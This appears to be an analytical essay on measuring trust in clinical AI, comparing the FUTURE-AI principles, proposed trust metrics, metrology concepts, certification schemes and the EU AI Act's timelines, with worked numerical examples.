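The later audit shows what happens without a good reference. British hospitals regularly X-ray a test object called the TORMAM phantom and score the image. Mackenzie and colleagues generally did not collect these scores, because the phantoms vary too much in construction. If two hospitals get different scores, the cause could be the machines or the phantoms. A certified phantom, with known properties and uncertainties, would let hospitals tell which.

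### Checking the six principles

A measurement scientist would want three things for each FUTURE-AI principle: a defined quantity, a reference to compare it with, and an uncertainty. Lekadir and colleagues name some suitable quantities but leave most of the definitions to developers, so this table shows what a careful developer could supply:

| | Defined quantity | Reference | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
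| Robustness | Yes: change in the score after a specified change in the input | Partly: the original image or a phantom | Yes, from repeated tests |
| Universality | Yes, once someone fixes the outcome and the patients: sensitivity or AUROC at each site | Partly: biopsy and follow-up | Partly: sampling error, but seldom errors in the labels |
| Fairness | Only after choosing a metric and the groups | Partly: the same outcomes, which may themselves be biased | Partly, and often large for small groups |
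| Usability | For some parts: reading time, cancers found | For some parts: a clock, or current care in a trial | For those parts |
| Traceability | For some parts: calibration error, drift | For some parts: observed outcomes, an earlier period | For those parts |
| Explainability | For some tests, such as fidelity | Usually none | Possible, but of limited use without a reference |

Robustness comes closest to an ordinary measurement because developers can change one physical property of an image, such as its noise, and hold the rest constant. They still need to decide how much change in the score is acceptable.

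For Universality, the quantity being measured is clear only if everyone counts the same cancers. The two sensitivities for Google's tool, 54% and 91%, were based on different counts of cancers, so they were values of two different measurands. Sampling error is also easy to underestimate. The Swiss tool found 23 of 35 cancers on Philips images (66%), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 79%. Hospitals that validate a tool on their own patients also cannot tell how much of the difference between their results comes from the patients, whereas laboratories can avoid this problem by testing portions of one blood sample.

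Fairness can be measured by many quantities, but choosing among them is an ethical decision outside the scope of metrology. A gap of zero between two groups is a target, but it cannot serve as a reference for checking whether the measured gap is correct. To check that, the hospital needs reliable diagnoses in both groups.

The time a radiologist takes per mammogram, listed under Usability, has the best metrological foundation of any measure in the table, because a clock can be traceable to the international definition of the second. But a fast tool isn't necessarily usable, and measuring a narrow quantity well can distract a hospital from broader questions that matter more but are harder to answer, such as whether patients benefit.

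Explainability has the weakest basis in measurement because nobody knows the correct explanation of a complex model's decision. Researchers could create a partial reference from artificial images in which one known feature determines the answer, then check whether the explanation identifies that feature. Success on these images would not guarantee that the method works on real mammograms.

Metrological traceability requires a link between a result and a standard, along with a stated uncertainty. A heatmap from an explainable AI tool provides neither, so Adel and colleagues use the term too loosely when they write that explainable AI supports metrological traceability.

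Much of the Traceability principle can be checked without measurement. For example, an inspector can find out whether a hospital has someone responsible for auditing the tool. Metrology becomes necessary when an audit produces a number, such as a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, and someone has to decide whether the tool has really got worse.

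## 2026: proposals to measure trust, and the limits of the comparison with instruments

FUTURE-AI leaves developers to define most of the quantities they test and to set their own pass marks. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (April 2026), Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko proposed 16 metrics for judging a clinical AI system, which they treat as an instrument that measures a patient's state. Hospitals use other instruments only after someone has calibrated them and confirmed that they suit their purpose, and Zabolotnii and colleagues argue that the same rule should apply to AI.

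The proposed system has four layers. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, writes to her clinic that she has started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. The combination can cause serious bleeding. A core of fixed rules checks her medication list and finds no problem, because the ibuprofen isn't on it. A language-model assistant compares her message with the list and detects the conflict. An escalation layer passes doubtful cases from cheap models to more expensive ones. Only cases that are still risky or unresolved reach a clinician, so that false alarms don't overwhelm reviewers.

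Each layer has three metrics, and another four cover the whole system:

| | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Rule-based core | Share of clinical situations the rules cover; stability of their results after updates; share of rule changes with a documented clinical reason |
| AI assistant | Share of the supplied information that is relevant; how recent it is; share of answers that stay the same when someone rephrases the input |
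| Escalation between models | Share of escalations that were necessary; cost per case at each step; reduction in false alarms from one step to the next |
| Human supervision | Average review time; override rate; critical cases as a share of all those reaching reviewers |
| Whole system | Evidence trail completeness; calibration error; share of actions within the permitted limits; stability of the metrics over time |

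Most of the proposed measures describe the system rather than anyone's trust in it. The comparison with instruments helps with some of them. A thermometer's maker states the temperature range in which it works, and Zabolotnii and colleagues want developers to define just as clearly what an AI system may do.

### Two of the metrics on invented data

Evidence trail completeness is the share of outputs with a complete record of how the system produced them. Zabolotnii and colleagues do not define a complete record, so a clinic with stricter requirements could score lower than another whose records are no better. Suppose one clinic requires four items for each output: the source data, the model version, the stated confidence and the reviewer's name. If each item is missing from 2% of outputs, independently of the others, the clinic scores 0.98⁴, or 92%. A clinic that requires eight items, each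 missing just as often, would score 0.98⁸, or 85%.

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that a human reviewer changes. Here are two clinics with the same rate:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs that clinicians corrected | 45 | 45 |
| Right outputs that clinicians made wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
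| Errors remaining | 10 | 160 |

Clinic A has a good system and alert staff, while the staff at Clinic B miss most of the errors. The rate cannot distinguish the two clinics because it depends on three unknowns: the system's error rate (e), the share of errors that clinicians catch (c) and the share of correct outputs that they change (f).

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Published studies can have the same ambiguity. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that a new way of scoring the AI's confidence reduced the override rate from 88% to 33%, and presents this as a substantial improvement. Clinicians overrode only 1.7% of the predictions with a stated confidence of 90% to 99%. If that confidence was accurate, between 1% and 10% of those predictions were wrong, so the clinicians could have caught every error or missed more than four fifths of them.

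*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the human agreed with the machine. A careful review of 100 accepted outputs at each clinic would find about 16 errors at Clinic B and probably none or one at Clinic A. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often a correct decision became a wrong one. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* would also separate overrides by specialty and seniority, since the average may look unremarkable even if a specialist rejects most alerts and a junior doctor accepts most of them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that reviewers need the time and authority to disagree.

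Another option is a trust coefficient, which *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) credits to Schmidt and Biessmann. It uses mutual information, which is how much one set of answers reveals about another:

trust coefficient = information shared by decisions and AI predictions ÷ information shared by decisions and the truth

A coefficient above 1 suggests over-reliance, but it is informative only alongside the doctor's unaided accuracy. Suppose half of the patients are ill, the tool is correct for 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy, and a doctor always follows it. The coefficient is 1 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.9. If the doctor alone would be right only 80% of the time, following the tool is still better for patients.

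### What the 16 metrics leave out

None of the metrics counts the dangerous cases that a system fails to escalate. If 100 messages needed a clinician's attention and the system escalated only ten of them and no others, it would score 100% both for necessary escalations and for the share of cases reaching the clinician that were critical. The metrics also include no comparison between groups of patients, no test at a new hospital and no record of whether patients got better.

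Zabolotnii and colleagues present the metrics as a conceptual framework. They report no trial and leave the methods and acceptable values to later work. They name the international vocabulary of measurement (VIM) and the guide to uncertainty (GUM), but neither is among their ten references. For their central claim, that trust in clinical AI is a problem of calibration and uncertainty, they cite the World Health Organization's ethics report and the FDA's web page on AI devices. More seriously, they equate metrological traceability with tracing a result to a documented source, whereas the VIM's definition requires a chain of calibrations.

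They are also too loose in calling calibration error a direct analogue of an instrument's systematic error. When a laboratory removes a systematic error from its glucose readings, each patient's reading tends to be closer to the true value. Removing a model's calibration error corrects its stated confidence but not its answers.

### How a system earns more autonomy

Zabolotnii and colleagues also want evidence to determine what a system may do. At level 1 it only watches and raises alerts, such as a note that the patient on warfarin has mentioned ibuprofen. At level 2 it can recommend a response, but a clinician reviews everything. At level 3 it can carry out a few clearly defined tasks, such as booking a blood test, under continued supervision. Zabolotnii and colleagues deliberately include no level with full autonomy. By contrast, the top level in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*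 (2026) is an AI agent that handles everything from image quality to diagnosis and follow-up with minimal oversight.

A system moves to level 3 after "convincing" evidence that it is safe and stable, but Zabolotnii and colleagues do not specify how much evidence is enough. A clinic could set a statistical target, such as 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions involve a serious error. It would then need to review about 3,000 actions in a row without finding a serious error, because the chance of such a run at an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

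Two later proposals give more detail on the procedure. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) grants autonomy for one skill at a time. Each promotion requires both evidence of competence and a person's recorded approval, while demotion is automatic if quality falls. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coordinating care, such as transfers to nursing facilities. It has a default confidence threshold of 0.9, which hospitals can adjust for each task, and a ceiling on the override rate. If clinicians override the system too often, the hospital adjusts the threshold, tries it out in the background and has clinicians review it before using it again. The ceiling cannot detect that clinicians have stopped checking the system, because they would then rarely override it. Wu and colleagues have demonstrated parts of the system on old records and do not claim that it benefits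 patients.

Utah is already testing something like level 3 on real patients. It was the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The state's medical board wants the pilot halted. State officials had waived the laws that blocked the pilot, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). By October the experiment included pilots by four companies, and two large health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

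### Is this a criticism of FUTURE-AI?

Zabolotnii and colleagues cite the FUTURE-AI guideline four times, always to support their own argument, for example that medical AI needs more than accuracy. They write that "trust that remains conceptual is not operational", but do not direct this at the guideline. They criticize it largely by implication, through the metrics they add.

In *Metrological AI Reliability Verification*, Zeuner and Couvreur (2025) of the Swiss metrology institute METAS discuss two general guidelines for managing AI, one from the US standards institute NIST and one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They accept that the guidelines represent good practice, but object that it may be unclear what properties systems managed this way actually have. Nobody appears to have published this objection against FUTURE-AI by name, and theirs is the closest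 version, but it applies to many of FUTURE-AI's recommendations. It also applies to the test that Zeuner and Couvreur propose, which covers properties such as fairness and transparency but lets manufacturers define them.

Other authors raise similar concerns. *Intelligent Patient Management in Viral Diseases* says that research on AI for triage and remote monitoring tends to lack a rigorous way to quantify trust, but it cites FUTURE-AI with approval. Participants at the workshop on which *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) is based named the lack of common terminology and the choice of metrics as problems for the whole field.

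### Two kinds of traceability

In *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (July 2026), Li and Plebani are much more cautious about the comparison with instruments. They contrast metrological traceability with algorithmic traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct, audit and reproduce the computation behind a model's output. Algorithmic traceability covers where the data and labels came from, which version of the model ran, how developers validated it and what they changed later. FUTURE-AI's Traceability principle and Zabolotnii's evidence trails are close to this algorithmic kind.

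Li and Plebani start from ISO 17511, the international standard for the traceability of values in laboratory medicine. They look for the nearest equivalent of each of its concepts in machine learning and explain where the likeness ends:

| In measurement | Nearest equivalent in machine learning | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|
| Reference measurement procedure | Definition of the target, such as rules for expert labels | Expert labels are not reference measurements |
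| Certified reference material | Curated dataset | It does not pass on assigned values through calibrations |
| Manufacturer's procedures and calibrators | Data preparation and training | A better fit does not replace calibration |
| Measuring system in routine use | Fixed version of the model in its local setting | Performance can change with patients, equipment or workflow |
| Systematic error | Bias, poor probability calibration, drift | The cause may be labels, sampling or clinical practice |
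| Chain of calibrations | Record of data, code, versions and changes | It is an audit trail for a computation |
| Uncertainty budget | Uncertainty of predictions | The right method depends on the task and the data |
| Comparison between laboratories | External validation | Success does not guarantee performance everywhere |

They recommend a digital traceability dossier for each model. It would describe the model's intended use, data, labels, versions, validation, uncertainty, monitoring and later changes. It would also record how laboratories produced the model's inputs. For the diabetes model in the earlier example, that means the unit and method of the glucose test, the make of analyser, its calibration status, the reference interval and any known uncertainty. These details matter because a model trained on results from one method may fail on results from another, even if the test has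 the same name and unit.

The dossier should also state whether the results are standardised or only harmonised. Standardised results all link to a common reference. Where no such reference exists, laboratories can harmonise their results by bringing them into closer agreement with one another.

The dossier would be a useful addition to the AI Product Passport, whose published sample leaves the measuring equipment for blood pressure blank. But Li and Plebani acknowledge that a complete dossier does not make a model accurate, and their paper reports no trial either.

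### Can a dataset serve as a standard?

Zabolotnii and colleagues write that reference cases can serve as calibration standards. The word "benchmark" comes from surveying, where it meant a physical mark for measuring heights, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). Some metrologists are trying to build similar references for AI. Schäffter (2024), in *Reference Data and Benchmarktest for AI*, presents a test platform from the German metrology institute PTB. A developer's software outlines parts of the heart on a set of scans, the platform compares the outlines with reference ones, and the developer receives a report that can read "passed". The British AI Standards Hub argues that metrology institutes could help companies by building test datasets from calibrated measurements.

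Li and Plebani object that a dataset, however good, does not do what a reference material does. Certified serum lets a laboratory correct its patients' glucose readings. But if a mammogram tool finds 90% of the cancers in a reference dataset, that result measures the tool's performance and provides no correction for the next woman's score.

A test dataset also loses its value once developers know what is in it. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) advises using a test dataset only once, on a finished tool. Keeping the images secret does not fully solve the problem, because a poor tool can still pass by luck. If the chance of that is 5% and its developer submits 20 versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing an analyser repeatedly on the same batch of serum does not create this problem.

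The answers may also be wrong. In *Zones of (un)certainty*, a study of people who label medical data, an annotator explains that calcium in an artery can look different in the next image of a heart scan, 3 millimetres away. *As if sand were stone* (Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza, 2020) therefore distinguishes the final label from the individual ratings behind it, which show how much the experts disagreed.

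Suppose three experts are each right about 90% of images. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 97% of the time. But if all three misread the same difficult images, the vote is right only 90% of the time. Scored against that vote, a perfect tool would get 90%, while a tool that made the same mistakes as the experts would get 100%.

Better documentation makes such problems easier to find. *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations*, from a project led by FDA scientists, provides a checklist for reporting how experts labelled images. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) provides 60 measures for the concepts in PTB's METRIC framework for data quality, with decision trees for choosing among them. Most of the accuracy measures require known correct answers or repeated measurements, which real medical datasets often lack.

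Researchers can avoid the problem by creating data for which they know the answer. Schäffter describes artificial heart traces from simulated patients, whose properties the researchers set. These traces come closest to a standard, but real patients may differ from simulated ones. Labels are categories rather than quantities, but this does not rule out a standard. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) note in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* that ISO already has guidance for reference materials with qualitative properties. However, most medical datasets lack an independent way to establish the right category.

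Another AI model can also serve as the reference. In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) used a large language model's answers to help predict when smaller models were wrong. Unlike Zabolotnii's metrics, their 15 indicators have been tested in an experiment. On medical questions, the indicators achieved a balanced accuracy of 66% to 84% for four small models, where guessing would score 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers classified as right and the share of wrong answers classified as wrong.

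For one model, MedGemma, the figure was 72%, and about 66 of every 100 of its answers were right. If the method did equally well on right and wrong answers, it would flag about 24 of the 34 wrong answers and about 18 of the 66 right ones. That could help a clinic decide which answers to check first, but not which to accept unchecked. The "right" answers in this experiment also came from an automated process that used yet another language model. Ermilova and colleagues do not treat the large model as a source of truth.

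### Estimating a quantity

The comparison with instruments holds to different degrees, depending on what a tool does. Li and Plebani distinguish tools that estimate a quantity, tools that interpret or predict, and tools that help run the laboratory, for example by detecting swapped samples. This last group mainly needs local tests of false alerts and missed events.

The measurement model applies strictly when a tool estimates a quantity, such as the diameter of a tumour on a scan. Suppose developers scan a plastic sphere with a certified diameter of 20.0 mm. The tool reads 20.6 mm on average, so they subtract 0.6 mm from its readings. If repeated readings have a standard deviation of 0.4 mm, the difference between two scans of a patient has a standard uncertainty of √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57 mm. If the tumour measures 25.0 mm in March and 26.0 mm in June, the doctor cannot yet conclude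 that it has grown, because the 1.0 mm change is less than twice this uncertainty, or 1.1 mm.

Even here, someone must check that the sphere behaves like a tumour, which has less distinct edges. Laboratories must make the same kind of check when they use a reference material in place of patients' blood, and they call the required similarity commutability.

### Predicting an outcome

The comparison with instruments applies only partly when a tool predicts an outcome. The blood tests that go into a risk score can be metrologically traceable, and a hospital can later count how many patients fell ill. But it can never observe an individual patient's risk, only whether she falls ill.

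Two perfectly calibrated models can therefore give her different risks. Suppose 200 of 1,000 women have a family history of a disease. Of those 200, 60 develop the disease, as do 40 of the other 800. A model that ignores family history gives every woman a risk of 10%. A model that includes it gives 30% to the women with a family history and 5% to the rest. If two thermometers differed this much, at least one would be faulty, but both of these models are calibrated, although the second is more useful.

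Yes-or-no results, which do not officially count as measurements, need another way to express uncertainty. Bilson and colleagues, who work at NPL, propose using the probability of each category. One way to summarise these probabilities is entropy, which for two categories is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when the tool gives each category a probability of 50%, 0.47 when it gives one of them 90%, and 0.08 when it gives one of them 99%. It measures how evenly the tool divides the probability between the two categories, not whether its answer is right. If the tool gives a woman with cancer a 99% probability of being healthy, the entropy is still only 0.08.

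Metrology's experiments are useful for clinical AI tools even where its definitions do not fit. In a study described in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and an AI tool assessed the images. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scan. In metrology, this is poor reproducibility, and a test on a fixed set of images would not have revealed it.

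### Fairness and acceptance

The measurement model hardly applies to fairness, because choosing a metric is an ethical decision and the reference records may themselves be biased. *TRIAGE* warns that a model can appear accurate because it reproduces past underdiagnosis. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups are ill, and doctors have diagnosed 90 in one group and 60 in the other. A tool that finds exactly the diagnosed patients has a recorded sensitivity of 100% in both groups, so the measured gap is zero, but the true gap is 30 percentage points. Better diagnosis in the second group would reveal this gap, but more patients or more precise calculations would not.

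Li and Plebani write that fairness and users' behaviour need separate attention, which also limits what measurement can contribute to acceptance. Piehl, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Between map and maze*, reviewed 82 papers on trust in healthcare AI. In 30 of them, trust followed from properties of the system, such as explainability or reliability. Like Fletcher, Piehl and colleagues warn that such properties do not guarantee trust. Clinicians may hesitate, for example, if a system's advice conflicts with their intuition or routines. Piehl and colleagues also ask who decides how much trust is appropriate.

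Acceptance can be measured to some extent. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests applying metrology to physical signals from computer hardware, and methods closer to psychometrics, the measurement of psychological traits, to the behaviour of AI. Psychometric questionnaires could also track how willing clinicians are to use a tool. But there is no reference material for trust, and a higher score is better only if the tool is trustworthy.

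## How the principles compare with trust standards for AI in general

One objection to the FUTURE-AI guideline is that it began in medical imaging and may fit other clinical fields less well. Another is that its terms are not tied to standards used outside medicine, so nobody can compare or certify results across sectors.

The first objection is partly right. An X-ray mostly records the patient's body, but a health record also contains doctors' orders, and the first Epic sepsis model seems to have relied on them. None of the 30 recommendations specifically addresses this problem, although a good evaluation plan under General 4 should expose it. The suggestions under Robustness 1 include scanning protocols and image faults, which are little help to a team whose tool reads doctors' notes and must handle abbreviations and copied text.

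There is little evidence on how much the guideline's origin in imaging matters. The audit of FDA summaries found differences between specialties, but some were based on very few documents. The review of drug-safety studies scored work based on health records, which shows that the recommendations can be applied there but not that they cover the main risks. Other fields are probably more likely to lack useful examples than to find the recommendations wrong for them.

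### Five accounts of trustworthy AI

The second objection requires comparing the principles with documents on AI in general. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares three of these: the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) draws on a fourth, ISO/IEC TS 5723, which defines terms.

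| | Status | What it applies to | What trustworthiness or compliance involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE-AI | Voluntary guideline | A clinical AI tool, from design to monitoring | Six principles and a general category |
| NIST framework | Voluntary guidance | The management of an AI system's risks | Seven characteristics: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, transparency and accountability, explainability, protection of privacy, and fairness |
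| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Technical specification | Systems and services in any sector | Meeting stakeholders' expectations in a way that others can verify; the relevant characteristics depend on the context |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard with certification | An organisation's management of AI | 38 controls under nine objectives |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding law | An AI system, according to its intended purpose | Risk management, data governance, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity |

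Raza and colleagues define robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances". A new hospital and a new scanner both count as circumstances, so this definition covers much of what FUTURE-AI divides between Robustness and Universality. A vendor that reports good "robustness" in this general sense may have tested only one of the two.

Accountability is another example. Raza and colleagues use a definition for systems that requires an action to be traceable to whoever or whatever performed it. A log that records the user's name and the model's version would meet that requirement. Traceability 6 is about who answers for an error and who compensates the patient, and a log cannot settle those questions.

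The next table places six questions about a mammogram tool under headings from three of the documents. The placements are inferred from the headings.

| | FUTURE-AI | NIST framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work on a new scanner? | Robustness | Valid and reliable | Accuracy, robustness |
| Does it work at a new hospital? | Universality | Valid and reliable | Accuracy, robustness |
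| Does it work equally well for different groups? | Fairness | Fair | Mainly data governance |
| Does it resist deliberately altered images? | General 2 | Secure and resilient | Cybersecurity |
| Does it protect patients' data? | General 2 | Privacy-enhanced | Mainly a separate law, the GDPR |
| Do patients benefit? | Usability 5 | No separate heading | No separate heading |

Privacy and security have no counterpart among the six principles. An audit organised by the principles alone, like the audit of FDA summaries, therefore leaves both out. The AI Act will require serious incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported to the authorities. FUTURE-AI has no recommendation specifically about such reporting, although under General 5, developers should follow the law. However, the guideline does have a recommendation on clinical benefit, which the general documents cover much more lightly.

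A shared vocabulary would not be enough to make results comparable. Dhiman argues that tables matching one document's clauses to another's can mislead, because the documents differ in legal status, scope and definition of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation's procedures, so a company could hold the certificate and still sell a tool that misses a third of the cancers on one make of machine. Under the AI Act, a tool's risk class depends mostly on its legal category, whereas developers following Traceability 1 estimate the likelihood and consequences of each risk. A tool could therefore be "high risk" in law and have only minor risks listed in its risk file.

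### When the AI Act will apply to health tools

A health tool can count as high risk under the Act in two ways. The first is through medical device law. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI software qualifies if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess it before sale. Most AI medical devices meet both conditions. Some devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, do not, because their manufacturers can certify them without a notified body. Lekadir and colleagues' statement that the Act classes all healthcare AI as high risk is therefore too broad.

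The second way is through a list in the Act's Annex III. According to *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues, 2025), the list includes systems that assess emergency calls, set priorities for sending ambulances or triage emergency patients.

The duties for both groups start later than the original Act provided:

| | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
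| Emergency call and triage systems (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need a notified body (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Earlier guides, including the one by Brodersen and colleagues, still give August 2026 as the starting date.

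One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A manufacturer that follows the EU's official "harmonised" standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. The Act's general wording therefore leaves the same gap as FUTURE-AI's. A manufacturer knows that its tool must be accurate and robust but does not yet have an official test for either.

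During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to a different part of Annex I, so that device law alone would govern their AI. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* welcomed this because notified bodies that specialise in devices would handle the AI requirements as part of their existing assessment. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the duties that make it meaningful. The final text left devices under the Act, though the rules for them could change again.

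A separate reform of device law, proposed by the European Commission in December 2025, would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, according to Taylor Wessing. Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal when it voted on 3 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations and so has an interest in independent testing, warned the same day that exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients. The reform is not yet law, so manufacturers still have to plan for August 2028.

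### The case for independent certification

The Act sets a minimum, but a buyer may want to know which of two legal products is better. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent certification could show this. It starts from what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones.

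Suppose a good mammogram tool is worth €100,000 a year to a hospital, a weak one is worth €40,000, and the two are equally common. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most their average value, €70,000. If the good tool costs €80,000 a year to supply, its maker will leave the market. A reliable certificate of quality would let the maker charge enough to stay.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that voluntary disclosure does not solve the problem, because a company that publishes its product's weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, while a rival that discloses nothing avoids these risks. This might partly explain why so many FDA summaries reveal so little.

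They rated ten existing instruments. Five of them are:

| | Impact | Measurement | Assurance | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Partial | Strong | Partial | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Partial | Strong | None |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong |

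None of the ten was strong on impact, and only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme for consumers, was strong on giving the market a signal. Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that no instrument requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. They propose a certificate whose higher levels require better evidence of benefit.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and some are debatable. ISO/IEC 42001 gets "none" for market signal, although companies can show its certificate to customers and Dhiman calls it the de facto way to certify an organisation's AI governance. FUTURE-AI was not among the ten they rated. Its Usability 5 recommendation would partly fill the gap the researchers identify, but nobody verifies whether a developer has followed it.

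A new certificate is also less necessary in medicine than in most sectors, because notified bodies and the FDA already assess many tools independently. It would be most useful for tools that these bodies do not assess, and for evidence of benefit beyond what the law requires.

Cost is a serious obstacle to third-party evaluation. The FUTURE-AI consortium dropped such evaluation as impractical on a large scale. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that certifiers could reuse existing evidence, such as test results and monitoring logs. But their example is the leading AI companies, which produce a lot of this evidence, while a small hospital team may have very little.

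They also want certificates to be comparable and to cover systems as people actually use them, and these aims conflict. The second Epic sepsis model's positive predictive value was twice as high at one health system as at another. A single certificate would not show that difference, while a certificate for each hospital would reflect the hospital as much as the model. A certifier could publish both the result on a common test and the range across sites, but each new hospital would still need its own validation.

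### A general checklist in a Parkinson's project

AI-PROGNOSIS, an EU-funded clinical project, has tried working from a general framework, ALTAI, the European checklist for AI in any industry. The project is developing models that predict people's risk of Parkinson's disease, its progression and their response to medication, partly from data collected by everyday devices. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* (Saad, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team used the checklist.

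They mapped ALTAI's seven requirements to six stages of the project, from design to governance. They also asked ten of the project's developers and data scientists to rate 19 topics as low, medium or high in importance, and converted the averages to a scale on which "low" is 3.3 and "high" is 10:

| | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.4 |
| Auditability | 7.1 |
| Traceability | 5.0 |
| Effect on work and skills | 4.8 |
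| Effect on society or democracy | 4.7 |
| Environment | Judged unrelated to the project |

Developers rated Traceability, one of FUTURE-AI's six principles, halfway between low and medium in importance. They rated auditability much higher, although FUTURE-AI treats audits as part of Traceability. How important the subject appears therefore depends on which heading a checklist puts it under.

The averages also leave out anyone who considered a topic irrelevant, so a topic that nine people called irrelevant and a tenth rated high would have scored the maximum of 10. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and included no patients or clinicians, and they present the survey as a way to set the project's own priorities.

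The team's experience is more informative than the scores. ALTAI prompted early discussions about what should happen if the system failed and whether people with disabilities could use it. But privacy law and ethics rules prevented or discouraged the team from collecting data on race, ethnicity and income, which limited its checks for bias. FUTURE-AI's Fairness 3 has the same weakness because it applies only where such data are available, so replacing a medical guideline with a general one would not have solved this problem.

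Saad and colleagues also report that some useful practices, such as numerical checks at each stage, came from the demands of the project rather than from ALTAI. This suggests that a general checklist can give a clinical project a starting point, but the team has to supply much of the detail. They did not compare the team with one that used FUTURE-AI or one that used no checklist.

### Why one score would be too crude

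Some researchers reject a common standard of trust for all uses. The same data can be good enough for one purpose and not for another, which is why the METRIC framework assesses data quality for a particular use. The harm from an error varies too, since a chatbot that invents a safe dose could kill someone, while one that invents a restaurant only wastes their evening.

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) applies this argument to AI systems that converse and act. It proposes measuring eight tendencies, including how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy and whether it gives in to a user who is confidently wrong. Each field would weight the eight differently, and the paper says a universal trust score "would be too crude".

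A small example shows why. Suppose two assistants receive marks out of 10 for calibration and for the suitability of their tone:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 9 | 6 |
| Tone | 5 | 9 |
| Overall, equal weights | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Overall, 80% calibration (diagnosis) | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Overall, 80% tone (companionship) | 5.8 | 8.4 |

A universal score with equal weights would lead a hospital to choose B for diagnosis, although A is better suited to it.

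General pass marks can be just as misleading. Raza and colleagues give an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, the lowest safety mark if at least 20% of its actions in a test are unsafe. No hospital should accept an agent that makes dangerous changes to 15% of prescriptions, but this rule would not give it the lowest mark. It might still score badly on other safety tests.

These are good arguments against a universal score but not against shared definitions. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin themselves use the same eight tendencies in every field. Raza and colleagues likewise report eight dimensions separately for every system and set no default weights. Anyone who wants an overall score has to choose the weights before testing and justify them for the intended use, which prevents a vendor from picking the weights that make its product look best. Neither proposal has been validated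 across the fields it is meant for.

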